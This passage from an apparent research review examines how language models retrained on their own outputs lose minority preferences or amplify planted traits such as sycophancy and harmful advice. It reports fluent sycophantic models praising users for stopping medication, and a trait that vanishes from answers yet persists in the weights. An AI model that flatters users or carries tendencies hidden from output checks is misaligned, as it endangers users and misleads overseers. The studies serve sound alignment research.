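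With only 15 correct responses against the same 26, the wrong answer would still narrowly win on average. The calculation also assumes the checker treats all wrong answers alike. If many responses share a mistake, the programs may copy it, and the most popular wrong answer would pass more often than the others.

The checks changed the majority answer on 5.4% of questions in AIME 2024, 10.8% in AMC and 12.9% in MATH-500. Some changes may not have been corrections, but accuracy was higher than with ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Counting only the responses that passed was less reliable, because the checker rejects many correct ones.

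The clearest gain was on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

### Questions with several right answers

Most of these benchmarks have one right answer per question, so a minority answer is worth keeping only if the majority answer is wrong. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study problems that are closer to the necklace dispute because they have several valid answers. In one task, the model must produce three-dimensional structures that fit limited evidence. They measure how many of the valid answers a model finds in a fixed number of tries.

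With ordinary majority-vote training, Qwen3-8B found 9.1% of the valid structures. In several of these tests, the models were almost always correct, but majority-vote training had taught them to keep giving the same answer and stop giving other correct ones. Measuring only accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

Rewarding answers just for being rare would also reward rare mistakes, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues have the model check each distinct answer against the rules of the problem several times, regardless of how common the answer is. Answers that consistently pass earn a reward, with a bonus for rarity. Uncertain ones earn a smaller reward without the bonus, and the model checks them again later. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B found 57.1% of the valid structures, slightly more than the 54.5% it found when trained with the true labels.

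On a set of math problems with several solutions, the method found 44.3% of the solutions, compared with 34.4% for ordinary voting and 68.2% for training with true labels. The method's score was still below the model's score before any training, so even this method lost some valid answers.

### Why preferences have no equivalent check

A program can show that 12 is correct even if most responses give 15, but it can't show that the long necklace answer is better or that a grieving person should get a religious reply instead of a secular one. For such questions, the closest thing to a valid answer is one that some people really want, and only those people can confirm it. A model that does the checking itself, as in *MS-TTRL*, can only apply what it has already learned about people's preferences.

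Tools can still help with the factual parts of a preference judgment. A search could have caught the false claim that Larry Page earned his bachelor's degree at Stanford, even if most raters preferred the longer response that contained it. But a long biography and a short one would both pass the fact check if they were correct, and the choice between them would be decided by a vote again.

Comparing the final model with human votes kept out of training could still show that the long necklace answer had lost its 25%. Unlike checking with a calculator, this comparison works only for views that somebody recorded.

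## Experiments that retrain models on their own outputs for many rounds

The experiments by He and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues stopped after three rounds, which is too few to distinguish a slow decline from a stable result. Researchers have retrained language models on the models' own text for more rounds, in one case 20. They start with a model that has a recognizable tendency, such as flattering the user, and measure whether later models show more of it, less of it or about as much.

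### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits, one at a time: sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, harmful advice ("misalignment"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), and pessimism about Nvidia's share price. A language model wrote the seed examples. In one sycophancy example, a user has decided to replace all their books with rocks, and the reply calls this a genius move.

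After each round, the model answered 12 questions chosen for the trait, and GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers showed it, from 1 to 100. With s for this score, a run counted as amplification if

highest s in round 4 or later − s of the seed model ≥ 15

Taking the highest of several noisy scores makes amplification easier to find, but a seed model that already scores above 85 can't meet the definition, however extreme it becomes.

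### Imitating the last model or preferring it

Roe and colleagues used two algorithms. In the first, the seed model writes text, and a fresh copy of the initial model trains to imitate it. That copy then writes the text for the next round. They ran this with answers to questions (supervised fine-tuning) and with free-form documents. The second algorithm uses DPO to continue training the latest model, with that model's responses as preferred and the initial model's responses as rejected.

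| Training method | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Imitating documents | Initial model | Amplified in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Previous model | Amplified in most settings for "lucky" and "bliss", moderately for cynicism, very little for misalignment |
| DPO | Initial model | Little or no amplification |

A model that imitated its predecessor perfectly would have the same amount of the trait, and imperfect imitation usually reduces it. DPO instead pushes the model toward whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, without a fixed level as a target. If each round continues training from the previous model, these changes accumulate.

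Suppose the initial model mentions luck in 10% of its answers, and each round of DPO triples the odds. If every round continues from the previous model, the share rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over four rounds. If every round restarts from the initial model, the share is 25% each time. Real updates aren't this regular, but the experiments with restarts looked similar. The trait grew in only one restart setting, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second round.

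When Roe and colleagues used imitation to continue training from the previous model, they found no significant amplification for documents. For hopeless answers, some runs amplified and others collapsed, much as with restarts. The effect seems to need both continued training and a contrast with an older model. The older model doesn't have to be the initial one, because "lucky" also grew when the losing responses came from the model two rounds back.

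Kim and colleagues' self-labeling method meets both conditions, because training continues from round to round and the labels depend on a comparison with the model as it was before seed training. The effect may be weaker than in Roe and colleagues' experiment, though, because the current policy writes both responses. In He and colleagues' method, the restarts and the reuse of human labels should make runaway growth less likely.

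Amplification usually damaged the text. With imitation, the "lucky" model ended up answering mostly in emojis, and one hopeless model kept apologizing. But the strongly sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication. Under continued DPO, GPT-4o-mini's coherence ratings often stayed high even as sentences became much shorter. In most of these runs, the number of plausible next words at each step rose along with the trait, so a developer who checked only for varied wording could miss that the model was becoming more one-sided.

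### How long a trait can last

With enough data, imitation can preserve a trait for many rounds. "Bliss" stayed roughly level when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and with a large enough seed set it lasted for at least 20 rounds. More data made the trait more stable but didn't amplify it. This fits the iterated-learning calculation, in which a model's original tendencies return more slowly when each round has more data.

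A trait can survive in data that never mentions it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated this for ten rounds. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one round and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first round, the rate fell by about a tenth of its remaining value each round.

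This loss also depended on the prompt. The models were trained with a default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-round models never mentioned owls, yet their internal activations still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl preference. Adding this difference from one tenth-round model to the original model's activations made the original model mention owls. A preference that disappears from a model's answers under one prompt may therefore still be present in the weights, but it doesn't benefit the user who wants it if it doesn't affect the answers.

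### How much chance decides

When samples were few, small changes in their number could reverse the outcome. The "lucky" trait grew stronger with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers in each later round, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. In the document experiments, "bliss" and misalignment grew stronger in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

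Roe and colleagues then repeated several experiments with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. In one set of reruns they kept the original seed model and changed only the later rounds. In the other they also retrained the seed model. In the two cases they highlight, keeping the seed model reproduced the amplification in 0 of 10 runs for "lucky" and 5 of 10 for sycophancy. Retraining it removed the amplification in both. The full set of reruns for imitated answers was larger:

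| Trait | Amplified with the same seed model | Amplified with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the previous model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes. Without it, only 7 of 110 runs with the same seed model amplified, so chance in the later rounds usually prevented a repeat. The highlighted cases were also noticed because they amplified the first time, and a result that was partly luck should be hard to repeat.

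For hopelessness, most of the chance variation came earlier, when the seed model was trained. The seed model scored 5 with about 14 seed examples, 40 with 16, and 80 with 18. Near such a steep threshold, retraining with a different random seed could produce a model that had barely learned the trait, leaving little for later rounds to amplify. This partly explains why the amplification disappeared after retraining.

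This is path dependence at the first step, and something similar could happen to a criterion with 16 examples in a seed set of 2,000. The numbers don't transfer directly, because the hopeless examples made up the whole seed set, while a model would have to learn a rare criterion alongside 1,984 other comparisons. Roe and colleagues also searched for the smallest seed sets that worked, so larger ones should be less sensitive.

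Chance affected the owl experiment differently, by changing how much data passed the filter. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving models with the same recipe but different random seeds. The filter removed between 3.5% and 39% of the number lists from six models, but about 98% from the other two because they kept answering in words. That left too little data to pass the trait on. The researchers chose two of their three successful chains partly because so much of those chains' output passed the filter, so the 21.1% doesn't describe a typical chain. The experiment does show that a filter can end a trait's transmission for reasons unrelated to the trait.

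### When the software repeats its random choices

Using one random seed for a whole batch of responses can make chance look like a property of the model. To choose each word, the popular program vLLM gives every word in the vocabulary a random number and picks the word with the highest ratio of probability to random number. An unlikely word can be picked if its number is small enough. With a shared seed, every response gets the same random numbers at the same position, so chance favors the same words in all of them.

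In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) reused the same random seed in every round of retraining. Training made the words that the seed happened to favor more probable, and the seed favored the same words again in the next round. For one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds. By then, a phrase that first appeared in two of the original texts was in every sample. When each response had its own random seed, the share of distinct sequences stayed above 99%.

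A phrase that appeared in two texts could take over only because the seed was both shared and reused each round. Changing the shared seed each round kept the figure at 95%, although in two of three longer runs a phrase still grew, to 15% of samples in one and 30% in the other. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0, the problem didn't appear in either of the two models tested.

Liu and Han found the same pattern of shared seeds in the code of one peer-reviewed retraining experiment, where three quarters of the texts released for one round were copies that occurred 54 to 60 times each. They didn't check how many other experiments have the problem. A rapid collapse onto one kind of answer is therefore weak evidence of what repeated training does unless the researchers report how they set the random seeds. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models Liu and Han tested became incoherent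 within three rounds.

### Gender gaps that grew while perplexity improved

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin reported a less reassuring result. They used 27,752 short biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's gender and profession. Each of the 28 professions had the same number of biographies, but not equal numbers of men and women. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on this human text. They then had it write new biographies and trained on those, repeating the process for five rounds.

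In the recursive regime, each round continued training the previous round's model. In the iterative regime, each round restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and only the generated text carried over. The experiments also used two methods to generate text. One gave the model the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human biography to continue, so about half of the average biography was still human-written. The other gave it three human biographies as examples. A control group trained repeatedly on the original human text.

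To measure disparities, they asked each model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. Their main measure is

gap = √(average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

A gap of 10 means that accuracy typically differs by about 10 percentage points between men and women in the same profession.

| Training in each round | After human text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
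|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | Not tested |
| Continue from last model, human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continue from last model, example biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restart, human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restart, example biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

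The gap grew in the first round in all four settings with generated text. Neither restarting nor keeping the human openings prevented this. The later rounds were less consistent, and in one setting the gap returned almost to its starting size.

Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the run that reached a gap of 20.4. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of damage appear. The first round supports this, because the gap rose by 2.7 points while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by only 0.2. But by the fourth round MMLU accuracy had fallen from 42% to 34%, so the damage was already obvious on that test when the gaps were largest.

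The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence by itself, since it was measured on each round's own training text, and generated text can be easier to predict than human text. MMLU also fell to 35% with human text only, but the gap did not grow, so general decline doesn't explain the disparities. General decline may even have hidden them in the setting where the gap shrank back to 13.5, because MMLU ended at 25% in that setting, the score expected from guessing among four options.

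Men were a minority of the nurses in the test data, at about 9%. After training on the human text, the model recognized male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds of continued training with human openings, the difference was 43 points. For attorneys, the difference in favor of men grew from 21 to 49 points. These two professions account for about two thirds of the rise in the average squared difference.

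The gaps for individual professions also changed erratically. In the setting with restarts and human openings, the nurse gap was 49 points in the fourth round and 12 in the fifth. The paper gives one result per round, without reruns, so it can't show how much of the pattern would recur with a different random seed. On another benchmark, SOFA, bias doubled over the five rounds of continued training with human openings. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, the rate at which they did so rose in the first round but was below its starting level by the fifth.

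### Political leanings in GPT-2

An earlier experiment also found that bias grew. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 news articles from American outlets, split equally among left-leaning, center and right-leaning sources. They then retrained it for ten rounds on its own articles and used a classifier to judge their politics. Right-leaning articles made up 53.7% of the output after training on the human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of retraining. The center's share stayed at around 35%, so almost none of the output at the peak could have been left-leaning, although a third of the human articles were.

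This is closer to a minority judgment disappearing than a planted trait is, because three kinds of article shared the output, and a larger share for one left less for the others. GPT-2's initial leanings seem to have determined which side lost. Before any of this training, 46.8% of the articles it produced were right-leaning and 47.9% were center, leaving about 5% on the left.

The generation method probably contributed, because the model always chose the most probable next word, which discards less likely alternatives much as a hard label does. The classifier's labels for the last rounds may be unreliable, because it was trained on human articles and the generated articles became repetitive and finally incoherent.

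Keeping 10% of the real articles in every round reduced the final right-leaning share to 41.9%, and accumulating all earlier data reduced it to 42.7%. In a second experiment, the real articles all came from center outlets, and the center's share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even when some of those articles were kept. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to prevent amplification, but the model was moving toward the real articles, which were meant to keep it from drifting.

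### Why planted traits faded while existing biases grew

The findings on planted traits and on gender gaps can both be true, partly because the starting points differ. The gender gap was already 10.3 before any training on biographies. Most of the planted traits were foreign to the model; hopelessness, for example, scored about 2 before seeding. If retraining pulls a model toward its original tendencies, as in iterated learning, it should weaken a foreign trait and could strengthen a familiar one that the seed data had suppressed.

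In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, instructions about stereotyped jobs and had it write new instructions from its own previous ones. After three rounds, a low initial bias had risen by 36%, from 0.080 to 0.109, and a high one had fallen by 26%, from 0.273 to 0.203. They interpret this as convergence on the model's own level of bias, but the two runs were still far apart when the experiment ended. A second measure, based on pronouns that matched job stereotypes, rose by 71% in the run that started low and barely changed in the one that started high. Because the model's weights never changed, this is only suggestive evidence about retraining.

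The starting point can't explain everything, because the gender gap also kept growing beyond its original 10.3. The measures differ too. Roe and colleagues averaged a trait over 12 prompts, which wouldn't detect a model that became more sycophantic toward men and less toward women. They also required a rise of 15 points, while the largest rise in the gender gap was 7.2 points, on a different scale. With restarts and human openings, the gap went from 17.5 in the first round to 17.9 in the fifth, which looks more like a jump that persisted than steady growth.

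The amount of training may also matter. Roe and colleagues mostly used between 30 and 1,000 examples per round and adjusted a small set of added weights, while Proskurina and colleagues updated the whole model on almost 28,000 biographies. To help separate this explanation from the one about starting points, researchers could plant an unfamiliar link between gender and a profession, then run the biography experiment unchanged.

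### A planted trait has no opposing votes

In the trait experiments, every seed example supports the planted trait. The hopeless model, for instance, never trains on a cheerful answer that somebody liked better. When a planted trait fades, the cause is therefore imperfect copying or the model's original tendencies, rather than a majority of opposing labels. In the necklace dispute, most of the labels favor the short answer and conflict with the minority's preference for the long one. The fading of a planted trait is thus only indirect evidence that a minority judgment would disappear.

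If "bliss" can last for 20 rounds, repeated imitation doesn't necessarily wear a tendency away. But "bliss" was the only tendency in the seed set, and a judgment that starts with 25% of the labels and appears in none of the hard pseudo-labels would probably be less stable.

Researchers could test the competition directly with the same tools. They could build a seed set in which 75% of comparisons favor short answers and 25% favor long ones, then track both shares through 20 rounds of DPO, with and without restarts. Retraining the seed model ten times for each version would show how often the minority's share survives and how much that depends on chance.
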